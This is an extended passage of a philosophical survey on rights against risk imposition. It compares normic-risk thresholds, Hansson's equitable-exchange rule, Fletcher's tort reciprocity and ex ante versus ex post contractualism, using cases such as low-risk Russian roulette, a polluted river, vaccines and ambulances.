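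A defender of the threshold could say that the million people hold the claim as a group, and that it covers any act that will probably harm one of them. But an airline that flies over enough people for enough years will probably injure one of them too, so this would ground the airlines unless something could outweigh the group's claim. A defender could also say that using the river will probably infringe somebody's claim under the Harm Thesis. That is a good reason not to use the river, but it is the kind of reason Thomson would give. Those who drank the water and stayed well would still have no complaint of their own.

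*Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (Song 2019) defends a more flexible view, the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis. On this view, high risks infringe rights and low risks do not, but a high risk can be permissible under any of three principles, based on consent, preventing disaster and reciprocity. Consent would cover the volunteer for a radiation experiment. Song argues that this view is better in general than the Risk Thesis, and it does avoid treating trivial risks as infringements. However, the three principles apply to acts above the threshold. Low-risk roulette and the river case fall below it, so a defender of the view needs another explanation of why they are wrong.

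### Measuring risk by what would need explaining

Smith keeps the threshold but changes the measure of risk. If A took a revolver from the pile, aimed it at B, and it went off, we would be horrified but not puzzled, because the bullet has to be in some chamber and might just as well be the one under the hammer. But if A's toast killed B, we would want to know how it happened. We would ask whether the wiring was faulty or something inflammable was beside the toaster, and why A didn't put the fire out or raise the alarm.

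An outcome is abnormal, in this sense, to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself. An improbable outcome need not be abnormal. A lottery draw of 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19 is very improbable, but it needs no more explanation than any other draw. The normic risk of a harm is high if the harm would be normal and low if it would be abnormal.

To measure abnormality, Smith ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is

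(rank of the most normal worlds where the act causes the harm) − (rank of the most normal worlds where the act takes place)

Suppose, for illustration, that the most normal worlds where A makes toast have rank 0, and the most normal worlds where his toast kills B have rank 7. The abnormality of B's death is then 7 − 0 = 7. Playing Russian roulette on B while B sleeps is strange, so suppose the most normal worlds where A does it have rank 3. The bullet is under the hammer in some of those worlds, so the abnormality of B's death is 3 − 3 = 0.

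According to the Normic High-Risk Thesis, people have a right that others not act in ways that make the abnormality of harming them lower than a threshold t. If t is 5, the game infringes B's right but the toast does not. Extra revolvers don't change this, because they add worlds where the bullet is somewhere else without making the worlds where it is under the hammer any less normal.

In 2024 Smith said that the normic risk of death in Russian roulette was maximal, so it could not be higher even if every chamber held a bullet. Smith's *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) extends the scale to include outcomes whose absence would need explaining. A full cylinder now carries a higher normic risk than a single bullet, which falls in the middle of the scale, where death and survival are equally normal. Smith still counts a middle risk of death as high. But one bullet and five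 bullets carry the same normic risk, since survival would be normal in both cases.

Smith therefore wants to keep probability. He thinks both measures capture part of what we mean by risk, which is why low-risk roulette may be less bad than the ordinary game but never as innocent as making toast. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, object that anyone who accepts two measures must say which to use in a given case. The Normic High-Risk Thesis answers this for rights, but its defenders then need a reason to prefer the normic measure.

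Some evidence for a second measure comes from cases unrelated to rights. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a bomb that will explode only if a certain set of numbers wins a lottery. Another bomb will explode only if three things all happen: the weakest horse wins the Grand National by a huge distance, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the monarch decides to include a sentence of Polish in a public speech. Pritchard judges the first bomb riskier even if the two explosions are equally probable.

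This impression might come from people's poor grasp of small probabilities. Hirvelä and Paterson reply that people usually correct such mistakes when they learn the facts, but that here the impression remains even though people know the probabilities are equal. Their reply is not conclusive, since an optical illusion also remains after we have measured the lines.

### Is this the right that B needs?

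Smith explains only tentatively why people would have a right against normic risk. If A's toast killed B, the death would be due partly to something like a gas leak, which A neither knew about nor controlled, so A would not be fully responsible. If A shot B in low-risk roulette, A would be fully responsible, however many revolvers there were. The same idea may apply to drunk driving. A drunk driver is unlikely to kill anyone on a particular trip, but if he hit a pedestrian, his drunkenness would be enough to explain it.

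This explanation seems to be more about A's responsibility than about B's safety. Suppose that A unloads a revolver, checks it, and then pulls the trigger at B's head for fun. Suppose also that people who do this leave a bullet behind once in 10,000 times. The chance of killing B is

1/10,000 × 1/6 = 1/60,000

That is ten times the risk from the pile of 100,000 revolvers, but the normic risk is lower because B's death would now need explaining. Depending on the threshold, B may have a right against the pile but not against the checked gun, even though B would much rather face the pile. If the right against endangerment comes from the claim not to be killed, it is odd for that right to forbid only the safer act.

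Abnormality also depends on the evidence. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. Knowing only that such materials release very little on average does not make a high level abnormal, so it does not make the normic risk low. If the materials had passed a thorough test, however, a high level would be abnormal because it would need explaining.

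This could bring back some of the paralysis problem. When A lights a wood fire, the smoke has a tiny chance of giving a neighbour a fatal cancer. If the cancer arises by a process as random as a lottery, the neighbour's death would need no special explanation, and lighting the fire would be like playing low-risk roulette. A defender could reply that the body normally repairs such damage, so the cancer would need explaining after all, but then people's right to light a fire would depend on the details of cell biology.

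The thesis must also allow for the severity of a harm. In the same reply to critics, which is about rational choice rather than rights, Smith accepts that we may sometimes ignore even extremely severe outcomes. For example, taking a route to the shops that passes some diplomatic buildings might slightly raise the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. He thinks a shopper may ignore this. If a right against risk had the same kind of threshold for every harm, people would have no claim against an act that might kill millions, if the way it would kill them was abnormal enough. A defender could require more abnormality for worse harms, but would then have to say how much more.

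### Why small normic risks do not add up

The normic account deals with distributed risk in a surprising way. Suppose there is a fairly normal world in which someone downstream comes to harm. In that world, the victim is some particular person, say C. So there is a fairly normal world in which C comes to harm, and the normic risk to C is high. In general,

abnormality of harm to someone in the group = lowest abnormality of harm to any one member

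A group therefore cannot face a high normic risk unless at least one member does, and if all the members are in the same position, they all face a high normic risk. In contrast, a group can face a high probability of harm even when the probability for each member is low. A million risks of one in a million can produce a 63 per cent chance of harm.

McCarthy did not give the details needed to apply this to the river, so Smith supposes that each person's intake of the chemical varies within a range and that the highest amounts are harmful. A harmful dose from either the pond or the river would then need no special explanation. Dumping the chemical in the river is worse because it infringes a million people's rights, whereas dumping it in the pond infringes one person's.

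Hirvelä and Paterson think it is plainly false that risks never add up. If one person loses a bet when a die lands on 6, and another loses when it lands on 5 or 6, the second surely runs the greater risk, even though both losses would be equally normal. Smith replies that the need for explanation does not add up as probabilities do. If a flat tyre and an empty tank would each need a lot of explaining, then "a flat tyre or an empty tank" would need just as much. He adds that if risks add up, they must also divide. The danger from one bullet would then be spread over every chamber in the pile, and low-risk roulette would again carry a low risk.

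This has an awkward consequence. Suppose that A's factory has 1,000 thoroughly tested valves, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing this year, and that any failure would kill B, who lives next door. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

Each failure would need a special explanation, so the normic risk to B can be low even though the factory will probably kill him. As a possible remedy, Smith mentions accepting both thresholds, so that an act infringes B's right if either the probability or the normic risk is high. B would then have a right against the factory, the badly unloaded gun and low-risk roulette.

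### The fenced river

Smith then changes the river case so that the land beside the river is private, trespassers face prosecution, and a high fence keeps people away from the water. If the chemical harmed someone, we would want to know how and why that person got past the fence. The normic risk to each person may now be below the threshold. If it is, dumping the chemical in the river infringes nobody's right, while dumping it in the pond still infringes the neighbour's.

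The fence lowers the probability of harm too, but we can raise it again by supposing that the chemical is more potent or that more people live downstream. The chance that someone will get in and come to harm is then still about 63 per cent, compared with one in a thousand for the pond. Other things being equal, the Normic High-Risk Thesis favours the river. Smith accepts this, arguing that nobody would come to harm under normal conditions and that anyone who did would be partly responsible for it.

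Some fences do seem to make this kind of difference. Electricity companies fence off substations knowing that somebody will probably climb in eventually and die, and few people think this infringes anyone's rights. But a substation is useful, and a climber can read the warning signs, whereas the man dumps the chemical secretly. Someone who climbs the fence to swim may have accepted the risk of drowning or of a fine, but not the risk of poison. The trespass excuses the man even less if the climber is a child.

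Accepting both thresholds does not help here, because harm to each person would be both improbable and abnormal. We could raise the abnormality threshold until the fenced river infringed people's rights, but if we kept raising it for such cases, making toast would eventually infringe them too. Smith points out that only the Risk Thesis makes the river worse in every version, and he thinks that thesis is untenable. He advises anyone sure that the river is always worse to look for a reason other than a right against risk. They could appeal to expected harm, which is about a thousand times greater for the river. But if only expected harm mattered, low-risk roulette with enough revolvers would be no worse than making toast.

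## Can a fair exchange of risks override the right?

Thresholds separate risks by their size, or by how much explanation the harm would need, whereas Hansson considers what the person at risk gets in return. A and B put each other at risk by driving past each other's houses, but both may be better off than if nobody could drive. In 2003 he proposed that such exchanges, extended to a whole society, can justify exposing people to risks they never agreed to.

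Like McCarthy, Hansson starts from a right against every risk. He calls it a prima facie right, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it. His "exemption problem" is to say what can override it. Even when the right is overridden, it can leave obligations, as the owner's right to the life-saving drug can.

### From two drivers to a whole society

Hansson reaches his answer by correcting two simpler principles, which the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls collectivist and individualist. The collectivist principle allows any risk that is outweighed by a benefit, whoever gets the benefit, so A may risk B's life whenever other people gain enough. The individualist principle allows a risk only if the person who bears it gets a greater benefit from it. This lets B veto almost everything A does, since activities such as A's trips to work don't benefit B.

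Suppose that A and B would each give up $5,000 a year rather than stop driving, and that each imposes on the other a risk equivalent to losing $5. A's driving alone leaves B $5 worse off, but a rule that lets them both drive leaves B $4,995 better off. The first step is therefore to assess a shared permission to drive rather than one person's driving. B would do slightly better if only B could drive, but A would have no reason to accept that.

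This covers only people who impose the same risk on each other, and most exchanges are more complicated. Suppose that B breathes the fumes of a nearby paint factory but never buys paint. B takes a medicine from a distant factory, whose fumes reach a stranger who buys the paint but doesn't need the medicine. B and the stranger have in effect exchanged risks. To allow for such exchanges, and for much longer chains of them, Hansson's next rule requires only that a risk belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to B's advantage.

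That rule is still too permissive. Hansson imagines a society in which one class leads a protected life while the other does all the dangerous work. The workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside society, but that is enough for the rule to permit the arrangement. He therefore adds that everyone exposed must get a fair share of the advantages. In its final form, the rule allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

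### The road and the factory

Ordinary driving passes fairly easily. Suppose all the other drivers in B's town together give B a one-in-20,000 chance of death each year. If we value a death at $10 million, that risk is a burden of $500 a year. B still gains $4,500 a year, and if most other residents gain about as much, the system looks equitable too. Drunk driving does not pass, because permitting it would add a lot of danger and be worth little to almost everyone. The rule also handles the cumulative risks that troubled Nozick well, since it assesses the town's traffic as a whole.

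Now suppose that a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-100,000 chance of fatal illness each year, and that people elsewhere gain $5 million from it. At $10 million per death, the total risk costs

1,000 × 1/100,000 × $10 million = $100,000

Someone who weighs total benefits against total risks will approve of the factory, because the $5 million benefit is fifty times the total risk. But each neighbour bears a burden of $100 and gets nothing, so the factory fails Hansson's rule. He says the rule changes what we have to justify. The company has to give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith, and not just show that the risk is acceptable as such.

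The company could try to pass by paying her. Nozick would let it pollute if it covered the neighbours' losses, which are $100 each. Hansson requires more, because a person who breaks even has gained no advantage. If the company paid each neighbour $300, each would be $200 ahead. But the neighbours would receive only about 4 per cent of the factory's net benefits while bearing all the danger, and they could reasonably ask whether that is a fair share.

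The company could also reply that the factory is part of a larger system, the country's industry, from which the neighbours gain a great deal. This is true, and the reply might be enough if there were no equity condition. But people in other towns enjoy the same goods without the fumes, so the neighbours can still complain that their share of the danger is too large.

Low-risk Russian roulette is a harder test. A general permission to play it on sleeping neighbours would put everyone in slight danger and give most people nothing they want, so it fails as a fair exchange however many revolvers there are. But if people can exchange different kinds of risk, A could say that roulette is his hobby and flying a small plane is B's, and that both are better off if each tolerates the other's. With enough revolvers, the risk from roulette is so low that this exchange benefits B. Hansson would probably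 have to appeal to A's intentions here, but Smith's case of the broken toaster suggests this may not be enough.

### Reciprocity in tort law

Legal scholars had already used reciprocity to explain parts of tort law, which covers accidents and other civil wrongs. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that people are entitled to compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks "greater in degree and different in order" from those the victim imposes in return. A homeowner poses no danger to aeroplanes overhead, so if one crashes into the house, the homeowner can recover the loss. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither can recover unless the other was negligent.

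Fletcher thought this explained decisions that judges had justified in other ways. In one English case, water from a landowner's new reservoir broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay, although his contractors had been negligent and he had not. Fletcher thinks a mine owner would have lost the same case in textile country, where there were many mills and reservoirs, because the neighbours would all have exposed one another to the risk of flooding. Similarly, most people have pets, children or friends who pose some danger to the people next door. These dangers roughly offset each other, but the danger from an unruly horse in the city is not offset in this way.

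Negligence fits the same pattern. Drivers form a community of risk, in which each contributes about as much danger as he or she faces. A careless driver exceeds the shared level and owes compensation for any injury that results. In Fletcher's view, all these cases rest on everyone's right to roughly the same degree of security. Under the rival approach, the test is whether a risk was reasonable, meaning that its benefits to the community outweighed its disadvantages. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Fletcher called his own approach Kantian and the rival one utilitarian.

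Fletcher also separates the victim's right from the injurer's duty to pay. In one case a gunman threatened a cab driver, who jumped out of the moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians. He accepts that the driver took an excessive risk, but thinks nobody could fairly expect the driver to stay in the cab. The excuse frees the driver from paying but does not cancel the victim's right, which might still give the victim priority in a public insurance scheme.

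Fletcher's principle resembles Hansson's rule, but it compares the risks people impose on each other, whereas Hansson's rule compares the risk a person bears with the benefits that person gets. Suppose two neighbours burn plastic in their gardens. Each saves a little on rubbish collection and loses more from the other's smoke. The risks are reciprocal, so neither could recover damages under Fletcher's principle. But the practice fails Hansson's rule, because it leaves them both worse off.

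The two also apply at different times. Fletcher thinks society's interests may require some people to bear more than their share of danger, so a nonreciprocal risk is not by itself a reason to ban or punish an activity. The factory could stay open as long as it compensated the neighbours who fell ill. Compensation might not help them much, because it can be impossible to tell whose illness the factory caused. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen people fall ill instead of ten, and nobody can tell which five owe their illness to the chemical. Under Hansson's rule, all 1,000 could object before anyone was ill.

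Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle altogether. He finds no compelling moral basis for it in fairness, standing or causation, and argues that two considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. An air ambulance could illustrate the second. It endangers villagers who pose no danger to it, but it also serves them, which seems relevant to whether they should bear some of the losses. Hansson's rule takes account of such benefits, though it does not mention who could have avoided the risk.

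### People with nothing to exchange

Some people are pedestrians but never drivers, as a Jotwell review of Oberdiek's work on risk points out. Under Fletcher's principle, they could recover damages from any ordinary driver who hit them. Hansson's rule requires only that they gain from the system, even if they impose no risks in return. Pedestrians who rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances gain from the roads, as do young children and people too ill to leave home. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson adds that an equitable system may need ways to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. For example, a blind person might receive free taxi rides.

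Jeb, the farmer who lives under a flight path but never flies, is a harder case. If he also gets nothing from the trade and services that depend on aeroplanes, Hansson's rule seems to give him a veto over flights above his farm. Hansson developed the rule largely to avoid such vetoes. Endörfer notes that many real practices similarly divide people into those who expect to gain and those who expect only to lose.

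On the earlier figures, the airlines could give everyone in Jeb's position an advantage by paying each of them just over a dollar. But an equitable system would presumably also have to look after the people it injured.

The more people a risk can reach, the more likely it is that some of them will gain nothing. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016) applies Hansson's rule to virus experiments that could help scientists control a pandemic but could also start one. In one hypothetical case, if scientists do no research, there is a 10 per cent chance that bird flu will mutate naturally and kill 100 million people. If they go ahead, they may find better ways to control the disease, but there is a 1.1 per cent chance that an accident or attack will cause a pandemic, which could kill up to 2.5 billion. The research lowers the expected number of deaths from 10 million to 9.66 million, so a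 calculation of total benefits and risks favours it.

Hansson's rule might not allow the experiment. If the new treatments reached only rich countries, people in poor countries would face the added danger without the protection. Selgelid mentions doubts about whether science benefits everyone equitably, but he also thinks that enormous benefits for the vast majority might justify a small amount of unfairness. He suggests that overriding people's right is acceptable to the degree that the exposure is part of an equitable system that works to their advantage. Under this more moderate rule, a small inequity would not always be enough to stop a valuable project. But a laboratory has to decide whether to run the experiment, and it is not clear what it should do if overriding the right is mostly acceptable.

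### Who decides whether the exchange is fair?

The factory's owners and its neighbours may disagree about whether the neighbours benefit. If each neighbour's own judgement decided the matter, the rule would in effect require actual consent. Hansson rejects that requirement because people would constantly block one another, such as by vetoing a neighbour's car or coal fire.

Leaving the decision to experts has problems too. Hansson points out that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that the chance of a mistake may be a large part of the danger for everyone else. Their studies can also miss serious risks. As a rough rule, epidemiologists can reliably detect a risk only if it raises the rate of a disease by at least a tenth. If people already have a 10 per cent lifetime chance of dying from a disease, a factory could raise it to almost 11 per cent without anyone detecting the change. That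 is an added risk of nearly one in 100, far above the most commonly proposed limits for a negligible risk of death, which are one in 100,000 and one in a million. A study that finds no effect therefore does not show that the factory's neighbours have made a good bargain.

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson discusses justice together with equal influence. This suggests that the people exposed should have an equal say in the decision, even if none of them has a veto. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* describes seven questions by Hermansson and Hansson that could guide such a decision, including how much the people exposed benefit and whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair. Asking these questions would quickly reveal the neighbours' complaint. But if 9,000 other residents profit from the factory, they can outvote the 1,000 who live beside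 it, so an equal say does not guarantee a fair exchange.

### An advantage compared with what?

Whether a system works to B's advantage depends on what we compare it with. The right against risk suggests comparing it with a world in which nobody exposes B to any risk. But Hansson holds that such a world would have no human society. Almost any society is better for B than none, so with this comparison the requirement of advantage would exclude very little, as his example of the two classes shows.

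Comparing the system with how things are now can make a bad exchange look good. Suppose the factory's waste killed the fish its neighbours used to sell, leaving them so poor that they would welcome dangerous jobs at the factory. The jobs are an advantage compared with their present poverty, but not compared with the lives they would have had as fishermen. The company could even create an advantage by threatening to release more fumes and then offering not to.

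The neighbours can appeal to equity, because a fair system would not have left them with such a choice. But then the answer depends mainly on the requirement of equity, and Hansson says his rule still needs to be made more specific. People who think fairness requires equal shares will apply it differently from people who think it requires only a decent minimum. The rule thus makes a person's rights against risk depend on a disputed theory of distributive justice. Steigleder instead starts with individuals. He argues that we probably can't assess the risks in a whole society until we know which risks individuals may impose on each other.

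A strict requirement of equity could also bring back the paralysis problem. In a two-class society like Hansson's, no risk is part of an equitable system. The rule would therefore forbid the workers from driving past one another on their way to work, although they might suffer most from a ban. We could avoid this by assessing driving separately from the rest of society. But Hansson considered society as a whole because people exchange different kinds of risk. If we assess each activity separately, we will find more people who bear an activity's risks but gain nothing from it.

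## Can principles no one could reasonably reject settle which risks are allowed?

Hansson's rule requires a fair exchange of risks, but it doesn't specify how to weigh one person's objection against another's. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, does. On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it.

Endörfer sets out two rules for deciding who could reasonably reject a principle. Under the individualist restriction, an objection must rest on what the principle would do to a single person, so people cannot add their objections together. Under the greater burden principle, nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. A reason counts only if people in a given position normally have it, so a neighbour's unusual fear of toasters would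 not count.

In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident in a television transmitter room leaves a technician getting extremely painful electric shocks. The staff can stop the shocks only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. No single viewer's loss would be nearly as bad as the technician's suffering, so the staff must interrupt the match. A consequentialist would have to let him suffer if enough people were watching.

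Here the staff know who will suffer. Scanlon also considers building new transmission towers, which would improve reception for many viewers but probably injure some workers as badly as the technician. He thinks the builders may go ahead if they take adequate precautions and the workers consent to the risk. Yet a slightly better picture matters no more to a viewer than fifteen minutes of the World Cup. If the technician's pain outweighs any one viewer's pleasure, it is not obvious why an injured worker's pain does not.

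### One vaccine, two kinds of complaint

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) discusses a case by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless a health agency gives them all the same vaccine. Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child but will leave each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying because the vaccine fails. The outcomes for different children are independent. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

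We can judge complaints ex post, by how people end up. Vaccine 2 will fail about 1,000 children, and the chance that it will fail none of them is less than one in 10^400. A child who dies could have had a life worth 8. Or we can judge complaints ex ante, by each child's prospects when the agency chooses. Vaccine 2 is then worth

(0.999 × 10) + (0.001 × 0) = 9.99

to every child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1.

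| | Strongest ex post complaint | Strongest ex ante complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 9.99 − 8 = 1.99 |
| Vaccine 2 | 8 − 0 = 8 | none |

So the ex post view selects Vaccine 1 and the ex ante view selects Vaccine 2.

The ex post verdict is hard to accept, since any parent who understood the figures would want Vaccine 2. The same reasoning would also rule out almost every useful practice, because such practices eventually kill someone, and that person's complaint will outweigh anyone else's interest in a quicker journey or a new bridge. Barbara Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, borrows John Broome's term "moral gridlock" for this result. The paralysis problem therefore arises even without assuming a right against every risk.

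Defenders of the ex post view can soften it by discounting a complaint by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it. Rüger favours a view of this kind, and Michael Otsuka and Joe Horton have suggested similar ones. On these views, making one slice of toast is acceptable because it almost certainly will not kill anyone. But contractualists assess general principles. If people make ten billion slices a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, a principle that permits toast will lead to about ten deaths a year. The discount then hardly reduces the complaint, because someone will almost certainly be in a position to make it.

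Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the ex post view. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position and credits Frick's work. Sune Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues only that the ex post view is still viable.

### Frick's case for judging risks beforehand

Frick's main argument, published in 2015, starts with a single child, Ann. If the agency were treating only Ann and cared only about her interests, it would give her Vaccine 2. Her prospects don't change if the agency treats a million children instead of one. The choice for all the children is a million such choices made at once, and Vaccine 2 is the better choice in each. If a child then dies, the agency can say that it did what was best for that child on the evidence it had, which it could not say to any child if it chose Vaccine 1.

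Frick's view can still distinguish between options with the same expected total. Suppose a Vaccine 3 will leave 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail 1,000 children whom a genetic test has identified. Vaccines 2 and 3 both have 1,000 expected deaths and an expected total value of 9.99 million, so a consequentialist has no reason to prefer either. But each identified child has a complaint of 8 against Vaccine 3, even ex ante. Frick's view therefore forbids Vaccine 3 when Vaccine 1 is available, although it allows Vaccine 2.

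### When nobody knows who the victims are

Rüger tests this distinction by supposing that the computer loses the test results before anyone reads them. The same 1,000 children will die if they get Vaccine 3, but for all anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed. The ex ante view therefore permits a vaccine that it would have forbidden if the computer had worked. Frick accepts something close to this. He thinks the agency may use such a vaccine if finding out which children would die is very expensive, because it can tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help, given what the agency could reasonably spend to find out more.

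Rüger's next case is harder for Frick. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the occupants. If you refuse to choose which, he will kill everyone. Disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the box made of ordinary glass, contractualists agree that you should spare her, because no one else stands to lose nearly as much.

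Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospects are

- if he shoots at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62
- if he shoots at the other 25: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box, so on the ex ante view, you should let him kill the person inside. Rüger sees no reason why painting the glass should change what you should do.

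The number of hostages matters too. With n people behind thick glass, the ex ante view sacrifices the person behind weak glass whenever

0.5 × n > 10

or in other words when n is more than 20. A consequentialist who added up the injuries would switch at exactly the same point. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating, since the numbers matter only because they affect each hostage's own chances. That is a fair description of the reasoning, but the person in the weak box still dies to spare others a much smaller injury.

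Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a version of the ex ante view that avoids these results. In one of Otsuka's cases, the government can stop a deadly pathogen only by releasing a different hazard. If it is released over Florida, Bob Johnson will lose a leg, and if it is released over California, it will kill exactly one of 40 million people, who has a genetic predisposition but whom nobody can identify. Steuwer argues that this Californian already exists and would face certain death, so we should not discount their complaint just because we don't know who they are. By the same reasoning, we should not discount the complaints of the doomed children or the hostage in the weak box.

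In a second case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick the Californian at random. Nobody is doomed beforehand, so Steuwer would allow the government to use the wheel, while Otsuka would still sacrifice Bob's leg. Steuwer's view therefore depends heavily on whether an outcome is truly random. If Vaccine 2 fails because of hidden traits the children already have, some of them are doomed from the start, and the view seems to forbid the vaccine after all. Many everyday risks may also depend on hidden facts that are already settled.

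Even where everybody knows who is in danger, the ex ante view can give too little weight to the number of lives at stake. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 others. The safety work would save two lives on average, but the ex ante view favours the rescue because no other miner has a complaint as strong as the trapped man's. It would still favour the rescue if there were 1,000 other miners and the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick thinks this goes too far, and lets other considerations, such as the total loss of life, override contractualism in such cases. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could do the same, and that a theory loses much of its value if it has to be overridden whenever its verdicts look wrong.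 John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concluded that the view identifies important considerations but may not provide a whole ethics of risk.

### The ambulance that cannot brake

Aaron James defends the ex ante view with a more familiar example. Most people think ambulances may break traffic rules, although this puts everybody on the road in more danger. James explains that each of us has a good chance of needing an ambulance, so we can justify the practice without appealing to the total number of lives saved. If speeding ambulances save five residents and kill one each year in a town of 100,000, and everyone is equally likely to be among them, the speeding reduces each resident's annual risk of death by four in 100,000.

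The philosopher Frances Kamm asks whether the town could also fit its ambulances with a device that stops them from braking for a pedestrian whenever braking would kill five patients inside. The device would also reduce everyone's risk of death, so James's argument seems to support it. Kamm thinks it would be impermissible, because it would kill the pedestrian at a time when running the risk could no longer be in her interest.

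James Lenman agrees with Kamm that if a policy is not acceptable to everyone at every time, it is plausibly never acceptable. The pedestrian in front of the ambulance can complain that the driver is not taking reasonable precautions against hitting her. Fried replies that the pedestrian is the same person who would have welcomed the policy a year earlier, and that contractualists need to explain why her later judgement should count for more. Lenman could answer that the driver now knows whom the ambulance will hit and, without the device, could still stop. That would explain why her objection differs from one that nobody could have known about in time, but it would not show that the town was wrong to choose a device that lowered everyone's risk.

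Lenman also thinks that a person may go for a drive because the risk is so small, but that governments must meet a stricter standard when they set speed limits. This is because, across a whole population, some people are statistically certain to be harmed. Fried objects that the risk per journey and the number of deaths per year are two descriptions of the same driving. Fried thinks it would make no sense to say that each of us may drive through a city at 40 miles an hour but that the government may let us drive at only 25, merely because it is considering more journeys.

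### How a risk can wrong someone it does not harm

Rahul Kumar, who also defends the ex ante view, starts from an account of what it is to wrong someone. As *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* summarises it, one person wrongs another by failing to treat them as someone to whom they owe justification. The account fits Russian roulette well, because the player cannot justify the game to the sleeper and so wrongs him in particular, even if the gun does not fire. The sleeper therefore has a complaint of his own, which Thomson's view could not easily explain. In the toast case, A can justify to B the risk of making toast, because B also has reason to want a principle that lets people cook. Making toast therefore doesn't wrong B, and A need not say that a small pleasure outweighs B's claim.

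Low-risk roulette is a harder case. If there is one bullet among a billion six-chamber revolvers and the sleeper's life is worth 10, the game reduces his prospects by less than two billionths. The player would probably lose more by giving up his fun. If we compared only these burdens, the sleeper could not reasonably reject a principle that allowed the game.

Kumar has a way to avoid this conclusion. He distinguishes instrumental reasons for rejecting a principle, which concern how it benefits or burdens people, from intrinsic reasons, which concern what it means to permit a kind of conduct. Endörfer uses the distinction to explain why people may not fire a revolver with five bullets in six chambers at a stranger's legs, even if they fully compensate anyone they hit. The sleeper could similarly object to a principle that lets others gamble with his life for amusement. But in Smith's case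 the player has no interest in the gamble and wants only the toast someone offered him for playing. To forbid that game too, a contractualist would have to say what is intrinsically objectionable about it apart from its danger and the player's aims.

### Do contractualists add up costs and benefits after all?

Fried sets aside games like roulette, because society would lose nothing we care about by banning them. She argues that contractualists face a dilemma over socially useful conduct that sometimes hurts people, such as driving and building. The ex post view forbids nearly everything. The ex ante view permits useful activities, but when people face similar risks and have similar prospects of benefit, the principle that is best for each person will be roughly the one with the best total. In the vaccine case, the option worth 9.99 to each of a million children also has the highest sum.

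Many contractualists try to avoid this problem by treating harms that are certain to happen differently from mere risks. Fried answers that no act is certain to cause harm. Even a loaded gun aimed at someone's head may jam. And almost any activity, repeated often enough, is statistically certain to kill somebody. The difference between the technician and the tower workers then looks like a difference in what we happen to know when we choose.

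Others say that people may impose risks as long as they take reasonable care. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, Fried (2012) raises a similar objection to a wider group of theories, which hold that conduct is wrong if it harms someone by breaching a duty of care. She argues that their supporters either do not say how much care the duty requires or measure it in a way that is hard to distinguish from weighing costs and benefits. For example, builders can't work out from a rule requiring "adequate precautions" whether they should buy a safer crane.

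The best reply to Fried is that the ex ante view and the consequentialist sum can support different verdicts when people's prospects differ. Fried accepts that giving a veto to people who face much greater expected harms would be a real alternative to ordinary aggregation, but she thinks such cases are exceptions. If Endörfer is right that many real practices have expected losers, such cases are common. The factory from the discussion of Hansson's rule is one example. Its risk costs each of 1,000 neighbours $100 a year, and people elsewhere gain $5 million in total. If five million people gain $1 each, a consequentialist approves but an ex ante contractualist does not, because a neighbour's $100 complaint is much stronger than anyone's interest in a dollar. If 1,000 people gain $5,000 each instead, the total is the same but the contractualist now approves. Hansson's rule would forbid the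 factory in both cases, since the neighbours gain nothing.

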